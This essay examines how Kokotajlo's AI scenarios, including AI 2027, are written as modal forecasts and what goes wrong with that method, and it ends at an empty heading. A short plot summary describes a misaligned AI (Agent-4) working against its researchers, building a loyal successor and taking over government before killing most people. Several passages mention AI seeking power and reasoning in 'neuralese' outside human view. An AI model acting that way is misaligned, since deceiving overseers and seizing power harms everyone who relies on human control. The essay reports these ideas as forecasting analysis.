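# Narrating the most likely path: the scenario method behind "What 2026 Looks Like" and AI 2027

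## How Kokotajlo's AI scenarios are written, and why

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, writes his predictions about artificial intelligence as dated histories of the future. He published "What 2026 Looks Like" alone in August 2021, and it covers the years 2022 to 2026. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a new story that goes much further, to machines that surpass people at every mental task and to what those machines then do. Kokotajlo published it in April 2025 with the forecaster Eli Lifland, the AI safety researcher Thomas Larsen, the computer science student Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. It was the first major release of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Kokotajlo directs, according to the organisation's *About Us* page. Both works were written by asking at each point what would most plausibly happen next, writing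 it down and going on from there. The aim is a modal path, the single trajectory that the forecaster considers most likely.

Arguments about these scenarios often involve two statistical terms, the mode and the median. The mode is the year in which an event is most likely to happen, and the median is the date by which it is as likely as not to have happened. The two can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives an invention a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the remaining 43% spread thinly over later years and "never". The mode is 2027, but the median falls in 2030, because the chance that the invention has arrived is only 47% by the end of 2029 and reaches 57% by the end of 2030. A story that puts the invention in 2027 uses the most likely year, even though the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that it won't arrive that year.

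In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the AI 2027 website to clear up misunderstandings. They explained that when they published the scenario, they had considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but their median estimates had been somewhat later.

### Writing forward from 2022

The 2021 scenario came out of an online workshop held on 25 and 26 June 2021 by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. Kokotajlo and the group's Katja Grace organised it. They credited the idea to John Salvatier and had already tried it on a small scale. Participants wrote vignettes, which are short, concrete, plausible histories of future AI development. In *Vignettes workshop*, Kokotajlo (2021) described the routine as writing a history, letting others attack the implausible parts, amending it, and repeating the process. One of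 his sample criticisms was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" Participants didn't need literary talent or realistic views to start, and people who did not want to write could come just to criticise.

AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) has writers revise each story until complaints about its realism die down. The group also stated that it had no systematic way to choose an unbiased set of scenarios. Revision therefore improves individual stories, but the finished collection is no guide to how likely any kind of future is.

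Kokotajlo's own contribution, *What 2026 looks like* (2021), followed a stricter order. He described writing a history of 2022, conditioning on it to write a history of 2023, and repeating the step for each later year. Conditioning means treating the story so far as true when judging what comes next. If the 2022 chapter has a company releasing a product, the next step is to ask how rivals and governments would respond, not whether the company would really have released it. Kokotajlo wanted to avoid picking an ending and arranging events to reach it, as most authors do. "Reality, by contrast, proceeds from past to future," he wrote.

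Kokotajlo claimed only that he knew of no other trajectory that was similarly detailed and clearly more plausible to him. This standard is modest because it compares the scenario with alternatives without assigning it a probability. A scenario with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening can meet it if the author knows of no similarly detailed alternative that is clearly more likely. Whether a scenario meets the standard therefore also depends on how hard the author has looked for alternatives.

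Kokotajlo acknowledged that he had to invent a good deal to make the story as detailed as he wanted, and that repeatedly asking what would really happen showed him how little he knew. At many points he kept a development he found implausible because he couldn't think of a better one and had to move on. He fully expected the real world to diverge quickly from the story. He said that anyone who later held that against his judgment should produce their own trajectory from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. He stopped at 2026 to collect feedback before writing 2027, and he meant to continue until the story reached extinction, utopia or something equally final.

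### How the team made AI 2027

AI 2027 starts over in 2025 and does reach such an end. The work took more than a year. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Lifland recalled that he wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Larsen joined about six months later, Dean worked part-time on the forecasts of computing power and security, and Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

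The team kept the forward order. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again. Rewriting lets authors fix an early chapter once they have seen where it leads. It also means they start the second draft knowing where the first one went, which they wouldn't know under a strictly forward procedure. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they were not trying to reach any particular ending.

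AI 2027 drew on feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and technical AI work, and on about 25 tabletop exercises, role-playing games in which a group acts out a crisis. The AI Futures Project describes a four-hour game for 8 to 14 people that begins in April 2027 of the scenario. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the coding work of the best engineers at an AI company, faster and more cheaply, and China has stolen a copy. The team starts the game there because it considers this the last moment in the scenario that comes near a robust prediction, after which governments may consider extreme moves. Most games end with superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at every mental task. All the games include cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have escalated to a world war. This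 range of outcomes is a fair indication of how much the scenario's later chapters depend on particular choices.

*AI 2027* itself includes a similar warning. Through 2026, the scenario mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores in a straight line. From 2027 on, AI speeds up AI research in the story, so progress no longer follows those straight lines. *AI 2027* describes the pace of that year as roughly a median guess, and considers it plausible that events could run up to about five times slower or faster.

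In AI 2027, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI systems to speed up its own research, and in early 2027 China steals the model the company depends on. Over the rest of the year, the systems go from automating programming to surpassing humans at everything. Researchers find signs that the newest one, Agent-4, is working against them, and a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it, Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, AI systems gradually take over government and the economy, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company takes a chance on a safer way of building AI, which works, and humans stay in control.

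The team wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. They then returned to the committee's vote and asked what would most likely happen if humans remained in control. The slowdown ending is therefore also a forecast, but one that assumes a good outcome. Lifland told AXRP that the team included it partly to see which decisions separated the two outcomes, and partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were. The team did not think the people in the slowdown ending were safe, since those people have only a few months' lead over China and cannot be confident that their fix has worked.

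### Reasons for choosing one concrete path

In 2021 Kokotajlo complained that serious talk about the future of AI was too abstract, with arguments about economic growth or about whether one AI project or many would dominate. A person can hold such views for years without noticing that they are inconsistent, but has to confront the inconsistencies when writing a dated history. Kokotajlo cited Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, who wanted somebody to write down world GDP for every year up to an intelligence explosion. Shlegeris said he could not produce even one consistent path unless AI took off ridiculously fast.

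AI 2027 supplies better examples, because its writers learned from the questions they struggled to answer. Saying which wrong goals a future AI might have is much harder than saying that its goals might be wrong. Lifland told AXRP that the team did not know, so they listed hypotheses and put the most likely one into the story, in which the AI comes to value for their own sake things, such as power, that were first useful as means to something else. He recalled giving that outcome perhaps 10% or 20%. The team also tried for some time to write a hopeful ending for a world in which slowing down for two or three months is not enough to make AI safe, but everything they came up with needed political assumptions they found unrealistic. Failing to imagine something is weak evidence that it cannot happen, but the attempt did show the team where their hopes depended on luck.

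Concrete scenarios are also easier to criticize. The AI Futures Project offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the team's mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Alexander hoped that readers would disagree with the story enough to write their own, and at least one did. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt called the forecasts "way off" and published his own, explaining that he could not gloat in 2027 unless he had put them on record.

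Another reason is that people can check a dated forecast afterwards, though some claims are easier to check than others. A reader in 2027 can look up how much a company spent on data centres, but people could still disagree about whether a government was "starting to wake up" to AI in mid-2026. Lifland also had a more practical motive, which was that a story reaches people who would never finish an abstract argument and makes the danger feel more real to them.

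In 2024 Lifland and others taught the method to a wider group. The *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* asked participants to write a scenario in five stages, from the present to superintelligence, and then to review and revise the results in groups of three. It also asked reviewers to condition on someone else's scenario by giving their own median date for superintelligence if that scenario came true up to a given stage. There were similar questions about the chance that humans lose control and the chance of a good future. Two reviewers who find a scenario equally unlikely can still learn that they disagree about what would follow from it.

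Twenty-three people filled in the feedback form, and nearly all called the workshop a good use of their time. They generally got more out of the writing than the discussion. Lifland thought the workshop's main value was getting people to do an exercise they had wanted to do anyway. Dean and a colleague later ran a version for a student group, dropped the probability questions and thought the workshop was better without them. They also added forecasts of seven AI benchmarks, which were too many for the time they had. These reports suggest that much of the benefit goes to the person writing, but they don't show whether the method makes forecasts more accurate.

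### Four things the method is not

At each step of AI 2027, Kokotajlo's team picks the development they find most plausible, even when a more damaging one is available. The scenario is therefore not a worst case, though readers easily take it for one because the race ending kills nearly everyone. For example, the team thought a superintelligence might be able to talk any human into anything, but they were not sure, so in the story the AI gets its way through ordinary lobbying and office politics, done extremely well.

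A modal path also differs from an **average**. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance of a war that destroys all of Taiwan's chip factories and a 50% chance of peace. On average, half the factories are lost. That figure may be useful to someone estimating chip supply, but the forecaster doesn't expect an outcome in which half the factories are lost. A scenario writer has to choose war or peace and write the next chapter to follow from that choice.

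The longest tradition of writing about possible futures uses **a set of scenarios**, usually without probabilities. Herman Kahn, one of its founders, came close to Kokotajlo's idea half a century earlier. In *Toward the Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener (1967) constructed a "surprise-free" projection for the next 33 years, meaning one less surprising than any other specific possibility. They adjusted trends using everything else they thought they knew, and projected a world population of 6.4 billion in 2000, where a naive extrapolation gave about 7.2 billion. But they deliberately left out wars, revolutions, famines and depressions, although such events had dominated the century so far. They admitted that a third of a century without surprises would itself be very surprising, and offered the projection to sceptics chiefly as a norm for comparison and disagreement. From it they developed a "Standard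 World" and eight variations, some more integrated, some more inward-looking and some in greater disarray. Kokotajlo's rule excludes no class of event, so a scenario includes a theft or a war if that looks like the most plausible next step.

The oil company Shell took up Kahn's approach and moved it further from prediction. Pierre Wack, who ran Shell's planning through the 1970s, argued in *Scenarios* (1985) that no single correct projection can be deduced from past behaviour, and that managers should make uncertainty part of their reasoning. He kept a surprise-free scenario in Shell's package even though it "rarely comes to pass", because managers recognised their own outlook in it and might otherwise reject the whole exercise. In 1972 his team presented six scenarios in two families. One family assumed that oil supply would be disrupted in 1975 (the disruption came in 1973) and varied the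 response: private enterprise, government intervention, or none. The other assumed that there would be enough oil. One scenario in that family required three very unlikely conditions at once: huge finds in every oil region, producers happy to drain their reserves for consumers' benefit, and no emergency that called for spare capacity.

Wack's planners thought the disruption was more likely than the comfortable scenarios, so the set was never neutral. They included the comfortable scenarios to show managers how much they were taking for granted. According to a 2013 Harvard Business Review article, scenario planning in Shell's style "has never really been about predicting the future". The AI 2027 team, by contrast, names predictive accuracy as its goal.

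Finally, AI 2027 does not recommend a path, but the team has since written a scenario that does. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, describes what its authors think should happen. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release in July 2026. Plan A uses the same year-by-year format as AI 2027 but chooses each step by a different rule, so it is only partly a forecast. As Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), America makes only good choices in the story, while every other country behaves as it naturally would and tries to thwart America when it has reason to.

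### What planners miss in a single path

People who have to prepare for the future object to relying on any single path, even the most likely one. A city that builds its drains for the most likely amount of daily rain will flood. Wack observed that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right but fail at the big shifts, when a company needs them most. He wrote that decision makers "have a right to know just how uncertain they are". Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* makes the same argument about AI policy, treating uncertainty about the pace of AI as the reason to plan for several futures. In July 2026 the nonprofit brought 46 leaders from AI companies, unions and other organisations to Washington to work through two very different scenarios and find actions worth taking in either.

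Kokotajlo's team does not dispute the need for more than one scenario. *AI 2027* presents its story as one of many possible futures, reports that the team explored many other branches while writing, and asks readers to write their own from wherever the story first seems to go wrong. The prize money and the tabletop exercises also help produce alternatives. In effect, the team proposes that its one detailed path serve as the starting point and that other people's paths cover the rest.

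This only partly answers the complaint. The two endings share one history up to October 2027, including very rapid progress, so they don't help a planner who worries that AI will stall. Collections such as *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, cover that case. In one of its scenarios, AI hits technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications. The team also doesn't say how much weight a planner should give to the other branches. It reports that Taiwan "sometimes" gets invaded in the exercises but gives no probability, which someone deciding where to build a chip factory would want.

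## What "the most likely path" can mean

The AI 2027 team wrote down what seemed most plausible to them, but "most likely" can mean several things here. It can describe a single quantity, as when 2027 is the most likely year for some milestone. It can describe a whole history, the complete sequence of events that is more probable than any other. Or it can describe a stepwise path, the history a writer gets by choosing the most likely development at each point.

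The stepwise path may not be the most likely history. Suppose a government has a 60% chance of regulating AI companies and a 40% chance of leaving them alone. Regulation could play out in many ways, the most likely of which has a 35% chance. If the government leaves the companies alone, one outcome follows 90% of the time. The stepwise writer chooses regulation, then its most likely continuation, and ends up with a history that has a 21% chance (0.6 × 0.35). The writer never considers the history in which the government leaves the companies alone and that outcome follows, which has a 36% chance (0.4 × 0.9).

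Looking ahead before each choice would fix this, but nobody can look very far. With just two options at each of 40 steps, there are about a trillion complete histories to compare. Similarly, a language model that always adds the most likely next word doesn't generally produce the most likely sentence. A commenter made this point below *Checking in on AI-2027*, an October 2025 post on the forum LessWrong that compared the scenario's early predictions with events.

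That discussion began when a reader mistakenly wrote that the authors had always called the scenario faster than their mode, and a member of the AI 2027 team replied that they had said median. Someone else then remarked that Kokotajlo seemed to use "mode" for the habit of repeatedly asking what is most likely to happen next. The commenters went on to work out several ways a most likely path can mislead, even when every probability behind it is right.

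### A history with nothing unusual in it

One commenter asked readers to imagine an image in which each pixel independently has a 51% chance of being black and a 49% chance of being white. The most likely image is completely black, because each pixel is more likely to be black than white. Yet almost every image generated this way is about 49% white. With 10,000 pixels, the white share falls between 47.5% and 50.5% more than 99% of the time. The all-black image is about 10<sup>85</sup> times more likely than any particular image that is 49% white, but there are so many mixed images that nobody would ever see the all-black one.

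Looking ahead doesn't help here, since the stepwise path and the most likely history are the same black image. The commenter added that the problem remains even when neighbouring pixels are correlated. If neighbours tend to match, typical images become blotchy, but the most likely one can still be solid black. Similarly, conditioning each event in a scenario on earlier ones may not be enough to make the story realistic.

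On AXRP, Lifland gave a version of this example with events instead of pixels. If something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the more likely option will leave it out every month. The chance that it never happens in three years is 0.97<sup>36</sup>, or about 33%. This is the most likely sequence of months, since any sequence with one surprise in a specified month has a chance of only about 1%. But the chance of at least one surprise is 67%.

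The world has many kinds of surprise, so an example with only one understates the problem. Suppose there are ten independent kinds, each with a 3% chance of happening in any month. A writer following the most likely path still omits all of them, and the resulting history is still more likely than any other specific history. But the chance of three years without any of these surprises is about 2 in 100,000. The expected number is about 11, with a 90% chance of between 6 and 16. Kahn and Wiener acknowledged this problem with their surprise-free projection.

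### The answer depends on the categories

In the example with one kind of surprise, the most likely month-by-month record is the one with no surprises. But if a writer counts only how many surprises occur, the most likely count is one. A single surprise could fall in any of 36 months, which gives "exactly one" a 37% chance, slightly more than "none". The answer changes because the outcomes are grouped differently, even though the forecaster's beliefs are the same.

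The effect is larger for questions that have no natural units. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a future AI will be aligned, meaning it has the goals its developers intended, and splits the other 70% evenly among ten misaligned goals, at 7% each. A writer who first asks whether the AI is aligned will answer no and then pick one of the ten. A writer who compares all eleven goals at once will choose the aligned one, at 30% against 7%. If that writer then splits "aligned" into five versions at 6% each, they will choose a misaligned goal instead. The way the writer groups the goals can therefore change whether humanity survives in the story, even though the forecast is the same.

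The member of the AI 2027 team gave the same kind of example in the thread and agreed that the mode was "not well defined" for most of the scenario's decisions. The mode depends on how the writer draws the categories and how much of the story so far the writer takes as given.

### Adding up the likeliest durations

Most of this does not apply to dates, because they have a natural order and equal units. Dates have a different problem when a story reaches its milestone through a chain of steps. A step that normally takes six months can finish at most six months early, but it can run late by years. Its duration therefore has a right-skewed distribution, meaning one with a long tail of large values. One commenter objected that a writer who adds up the most likely duration of each step will usually date the milestone too early.

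An example with lognormal distributions, whose logarithms follow a bell curve, shows how large the error can be. Suppose there are five independent steps, each with a median duration of 6 months and a spread (sigma) of 0.8. Each step then has about a two-in-three chance of taking between 2.7 and 13.4 months. Its most likely duration is 6 × e<sup>−0.64</sup>, or about 3.2 months, and its mean is 6 × e<sup>0.32</sup>, or about 8.3 months.

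| | One step | Five of these added up | Actual figure for the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 3.2 months | 16 months | roughly 32 months |
| Median | 6 months | 30 months | roughly 38 months |
| Mean | 8.3 months | 41 months | 41 months |

A story in which each of the five steps takes its most likely duration finishes in 16 months, but the chance of finishing that quickly in reality is only about 1%. Using median durations instead reduces the error but doesn't remove it. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* mentions a related gap in the team's own modelling, where setting every parameter to its median sometimes gives a significantly different date from the median of many simulations in which the parameters vary.

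The commenter allowed for an exception if the steps were correlated in a very particular way. Suppose one cause stretches or shrinks all five steps by the same factor. The total is then five times the length of one step, and its mode really is 16 months, although its median is 30 and its mean is still 41. AI progress has common causes, such as the supply of computing power, so the true error is probably between those of the independent case and this one. In both cases, the story takes less time than the median.

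### What the team was trying to produce

The team applied the stepwise rule loosely. In the thread, the team member used "mode" only for the year a superhuman coder was most likely to arrive, as judged from the scenario's starting point. For everything else, the team chose what felt most likely at each point, mostly without calculating anything, while trying to keep the story from becoming degenerate, which here means so uneventful that nobody would expect it.

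Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to choose the most likely answer to the big questions, such as timing, whether the AIs were misaligned and how involved the government got. They then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. He said the overall goal was to make the scenario as plausible as possible at its level of detail.

In *Checking in on AI-2027*, the team member gave new algorithms as an example. A writer who considered the candidates month by month might never include one, because each had much less than a 50% chance of arriving in any given month. The team thought some improvements would probably arrive before the superhuman coder, so they assumed that some would and picked the most likely ones. The story therefore includes "neuralese recurrence", which lets an AI reason in its own internal numbers instead of written words, and a bank of memories that its copies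 share.

This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about missing surprises, and it makes the number of breakthroughs more realistic. But the choice of categories still matters. The team first asked whether the AI would be misaligned, then which goal it would have, and the opposite order could have produced a different story. Their order is defensible because they thought misalignment was more likely overall in this scenario. But a reader who wants to test that belief needs the probability for the first question, which they can't get from the story itself.

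Lifland also thought the team had probably kept the story too normal. "Maybe we should have sampled more crazy things happening," he told AXRP, though he recognized that critics can pick out any one strange event and correctly say that it probably won't happen.

### Forecasting the totals first

The commenter who gave the pixel example suggested a remedy from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains the behaviour of matter from the motion of its particles. Physicists work with measurable coarse properties, such as temperature and pressure, rather than the most likely exact arrangement of the particles in a box, which is of no use to them. A forecaster could likewise choose a summary quantity, such as the number of breakthrough discoveries by a certain date, and find its most likely value.

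A scenario writer would therefore forecast a few summary quantities first, then write a typical history that fits them. In the example with ten kinds of surprise, the writer would start with a total of about 11, spread them over the three years and work out what each would lead to. The forecast is that about that many events of that general kind will happen, not that those particular 11 will.

The AI 2027 team did some of this. Lifland told AXRP that they made most of their computing power forecast early and used it in the scenario. A panel beside the text shows numerical forecasts as the story advances. The team could change the computing figures later without changing much else. Moving the main milestones was far harder, so the separate milestone forecasts mostly served to explain the team's reasoning.

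Choosing summary quantities still takes judgment, and the problem of categories remains in a milder form. Someone has to decide what counts as a breakthrough and whether to group a small border clash with a world war. The central values may also form an unlikely combination. Suppose a forecaster thinks two outcomes are equally likely. In one, AI overtakes people in 2027 with governments barely involved. In the other, it does so in 2035, after governments have taken control of the companies. A story in which AI overtakes people in 2031 with governments partly involved would be midway between the two, but the forecaster doesn't expect anything like it.

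Many different histories fit any set of totals, so the writer also has to choose among them. The writer could roll dice, with the odds set to their own probabilities. This would keep personal taste out of the choice and give about the right number of surprises on average, but each set of rolls would give a different story, and there would be no particular reason to call any one of them the most likely path. If the writer chooses by hand, a liking for drama can influence the choice.

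### Why the story happens in 2027

Kokotajlo labelled the 2021 post "Daniel's median future". A whole history can't strictly be a median, because histories, unlike dates, can't be put in order. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI at that time was about 2029, according to the AI Futures Project. His story stopped in 2026, so he didn't have to choose an arrival year for it.

By the end of 2022 Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2027. It was still 2027 in January 2024, when work on the first draft began, so the team set the arrival of AGI in that year. In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved his median to 2028, though 2027 remained his mode. He attributed the change mostly to an argument that Lifland and the forecaster Nikola Jurkovic had been developing. They estimated when AI would master a set of research-engineering tests, then added time for the gaps between those tests and real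 work.

The team considered moving the story back a year. Kokotajlo later explained that this would have taken a lot of time without changing the implications, and that they would have rewritten it if their modelling had made 2027 look implausible. They disclosed the change in a footnote. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander said they kept the date because it was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction "and because it would be annoying to change".

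This history weakens one of the complaints from the thread. The team began with Kokotajlo's overall judgment about the date, which could already allow for delays that nobody could name in advance, rather than reaching 2027 by adding up the most likely length of each step. The error from skewed durations is therefore more a danger of the method as Kokotajlo describes it than an explanation of why the scenario uses 2027. The team also wrote the story forward toward a date that was already set. The team member in *Checking in on AI-2027* described the trajectory as the team's best guess given the AGI timeline it depicts, which is a narrower claim than saying the timeline is also a best guess.

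Other members of the team expected AGI later than Kokotajlo did. Lifland's median was 2030 for a superhuman coder and 2031 for AGI. Alexander wrote that he and others had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". On that reading, events had about a one in five chance of going at least that fast.

Other forecasts also had a gap of several years between mode and median. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an April 2025 commentary by Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed to forecasts on the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold. Both peaked in 2027 and had a median of 2031.

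### Is it fair to use the mode?

Some readers thought the title overstated what the authors believed. Randaly (2025), in *Comments on "AI 2027"*, called the name "very odd", since the published medians for a superhuman coder were 2028, 2030 and 2033. Randaly argued that, by the forecasters' own numbers, events would discredit the warning just before people needed it. Lifland replied that the 2028 and 2033 medians belonged to people who had worked on the timelines forecast but had not written the scenario, and that everyone who worked on that forecast had a modal year of roughly 2027. His reply clarifies who believed what, but it doesn't address the worry that the warning would be discredited too soon, which depends on how the public would react to an uneventful 2027.

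One co-author has defended the choice, arguing that scenarios in general may use the mode as long as the date falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors are open about it. The co-author added that AI 2027 was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, because giving one person the final say seemed better than writing by committee, but conceded that pushing for a date between the authors' views would probably have been reasonable.

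The percentile rule is good if the writer applies it to the final date. Alexander's "80th percentile fast" scenario passes because it corresponds to the 20th percentile of arrival dates. In the example of the five lognormal steps, the mode of each step falls at about the 21st percentile, so each would pass if checked separately. But the sum of the modes falls near the 1st percentile of the total and fails badly, which a writer who checked only the individual steps would miss.

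Openness was the harder condition to meet. In early 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his forecast. The AI Futures Project says that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old mode, 2027, with the result of running the team's new forecasting model with median settings. Those settings were Lifland's, which the model's website displayed by default, but the articles treated the result as Kokotajlo's view. The Washington Post also compared the old mode with a new median that Kokotajlo had posted on social media. The magazine Inc reported in a headline that he predicted AI "Would End Humanity in 2027", although nearly everyone in the story's race ending dies in 2030.

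Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move later, from 2028 to December 2030. Measuring from 2027 made this shift of roughly two and a half years look about a year longer. The team called the comparison wrong but admitted the mistake was easy to make, since they had not displayed their old medians or their new modes very prominently. They have since changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first.

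## Whether storytelling distorts the forecast

The newspapers that mixed up Kokotajlo's mode and median show that readers can misunderstand a scenario even when its authors have published the right numbers. Writing a forecast as a story could also bias the forecast itself, by tempting authors to choose exciting events over likely ones. These problems are separate, since readers could become overconfident in an unbiased scenario or remain unconvinced by a biased one.

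### The charge of drama

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, called AI 2027 fiction crafted to look like science. He guessed that its authors had taken one nightmare and made it vivid, without using a decision tree, a diagram that gives each branch a probability. He found no serious analysis of alternatives. He also noted that the story tends to move to a political scene when it needs a more powerful AI. For example, readers learn that the president has seen an early version of Agent-3 in a briefing, which makes them less likely to wonder how anyone built it.

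Marcus was guessing about motives, but some circumstances support his guess. The team wanted to reach people who would never finish an abstract argument, so it had a reason to prefer gripping events. Alexander rewrote drafts to make them engaging, and Lifland told AXRP that Alexander probably contributed a great deal to the project's success, though he worked on it for much less time than the others.

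A scenario can also become unrealistically dramatic without the writer choosing any implausible event. Suppose a writer faces 20 decisions, each between two equally likely developments, and picks the more exciting one every time. The writer could honestly say that no choice was less plausible than its alternative, but the chance of all 20 exciting developments happening is about one in a million.

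The authors think they erred in the opposite direction from the one Marcus worries about. Lifland worries that they included too few wild events. Kokotajlo has described AI 2027 as more toned down than his 2021 scenario, because it had several authors, more scrutiny and limited space. They cut many subplots and ideas he had liked. One reader who admired the 2021 piece found the new one "very ordinary". The authors are judging their own work, but reviewers who attack whatever looks implausible do discourage writers from choosing the more exciting event. Lifland also described himself, Kokotajlo and Larsen as the people who worked on all aspects of the content, so Alexander's rewriting probably changed the scenes and prose more than the events.

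Marcus is right that the team published no decision tree. Lifland said they never worked out in much detail what they were optimising for. Marcus's complaint about alternatives is weaker, because the scenario has a second ending, which he mentions only in a footnote. But both endings follow the same two years of rapid progress, which Marcus doubts.

### Few setbacks and high stakes

Max Harms, who shares much of the team's pessimism, objected that the story runs too smoothly. He blamed the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take by imagining that everything goes to plan. He suggested that anyone who has built a bike shed by thinking through the most plausible next step knows how badly that can go. He listed events that might interrupt AI development, including tariffs on chips, a war over Taiwan and the discovery that an important chief executive is a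 criminal. Some surprises would speed AI up, but he thought they couldn't speed it up as much as firm regulation or a collapse of civilisation could slow it down.

A scenario that leaves out interruptions because each is unlikely will have calmer months, but it can end with a far more powerful AI. Suppose some measure of AI ability doubles every four months. Over three uninterrupted years it doubles nine times and grows 512-fold. If a war, a lawsuit and a failed training run together halt progress for a year, it doubles six times and grows 64-fold. So Lifland and Marcus can both be right when Lifland says too little happens in AI 2027 and Marcus says its stakes are too high.

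A taste for drama could distort the forecast by influencing which complications the writers keep. AI 2027 includes the theft of an AI, a leak to the *New York Times* and a 6–4 committee vote, all of which make good scenes. A shortage of electrical transformers might matter as much, but it would make a dull scene. The close vote is harder to judge, because a novelist would choose it for suspense, while a forecaster might choose it to give both endings a plausible starting point.

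Harms's objection applies more to the pace of events within 2027 than to the choice of year, which the team took from Kokotajlo's overall judgment. Adding a disaster also does not always slow the story. Harms first thought that trouble around Taiwan in August 2027 would delay the AI that the scenario places in September, but he became less confident after another researcher pointed out that the effects would lag. A messier version of AI 2027 would probably be slower, but it might not be more reassuring. Some of the disorder Harms expected would make matters worse, including weaker security, more rogue AI agents and public confusion over whether AIs are people.

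A third complaint is that the events sound like science fiction. Kokotajlo argued in 2026 that this is no evidence against them. He is right about the events themselves. Novelists wrote about trips to the Moon long before anyone went there, and their books did not make the journey less likely. But a resemblance to a film may still be a sign that the forecaster borrowed from it, which readers can check by asking for the causal steps. Marcus compared the scenario's "neuralese recurrence" to the positronic brains of *Star Trek*. Harms raised the same doubt more usefully when he said that neuralese needs an algorithmic breakthrough before anyone can train it efficiently, and that he was very unsure whether this would come in time.

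### How detail persuades

Each detail added to a story makes the whole story less likely, or at best leaves its probability unchanged. For example, a flood caused by an earthquake can't be more likely than a flood from any cause. Judging the more detailed event to be more likely is called the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known example, which Marcus alluded to, people read about a politically active woman called Linda and often think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

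The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested professionals as well as students. In July 1982 they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations that year. The geometric mean (an average suited to very small percentages) of the estimates, published in 1983, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events together. The forecasters therefore rated the combination more than three times as likely as the suspension alone. The effect was smaller for a question about American oil consumption, where they gave a 0.22% chance to a 30%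 fall and a 0.36% chance to a dramatic rise in prices and a 30% fall together.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, and it is unclear which group made the larger mistake. Mentioning the invasion may have reminded the second group of a route to a diplomatic break that the first group had overlooked, in which case the shorter question produced the worse estimate. This would favour scenarios, since a good one can show readers a danger they had missed.

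Tversky and Kahneman suspected instead that people's high answer to an easier question, how likely a diplomatic break would be *after* an invasion, raised their estimate of how likely both events were. Readers of a long scenario can make this mistake at every chapter, because they keep asking whether the next event follows from the last. If ten events each have an 80% chance given everything before them, every step will feel natural, but the chance of the whole sequence is only about 11%. Tversky and Kahneman also warned that scenarios make outcomes reached through a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, seem more likely than equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. This is close to Harms's complaint about smoothness.

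In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported what happened when he asked political experts to work through scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, according to Econlib (2006), the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. The experts had also raised their estimates for events that did not happen, so the exercise made them less accurate.

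Tetlock had found that "foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt their own, generally forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory. In the scenario exercises, however, foxes with expertise in the subject did worst, because they took each new possibility seriously while hedgehogs dismissed the odd ones. Steve LeCompte adds in his review of the book, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, that scenarios inflated probabilities more when they were more detailed, and more when they described change than when they described continuity. He describes the evidence of lost accuracy as limited.

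Because the exercise raises the probability of change more than that of stability, scaling the numbers back to 100% would not fully correct them. Suppose an expert starts with a 70% chance that Canada stays as it is and a 10% chance for each of three kinds of break-up. After the exercise, the expert gives 74% to stability and 28% to each break-up, which add up to 158%. Dividing everything by 1.58 gives 47% for stability and about 18% for each break-up, so the total chance of a break-up has risen from 30% to 53%.

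Spending more than a year imagining one rapid transformation could plausibly bias people's forecasts toward it, but the recorded shifts don't all point that way. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI shifted later by a year while the team was writing. Lifland said his own forecast moved earlier at first and then a bit later. He attributed both men's changes at least partly to their timelines modelling, so the changes are weak evidence about the effect of storytelling. Still, working on the story didn't prevent Kokotajlo from finding its date less likely.

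### What a low probability refutes

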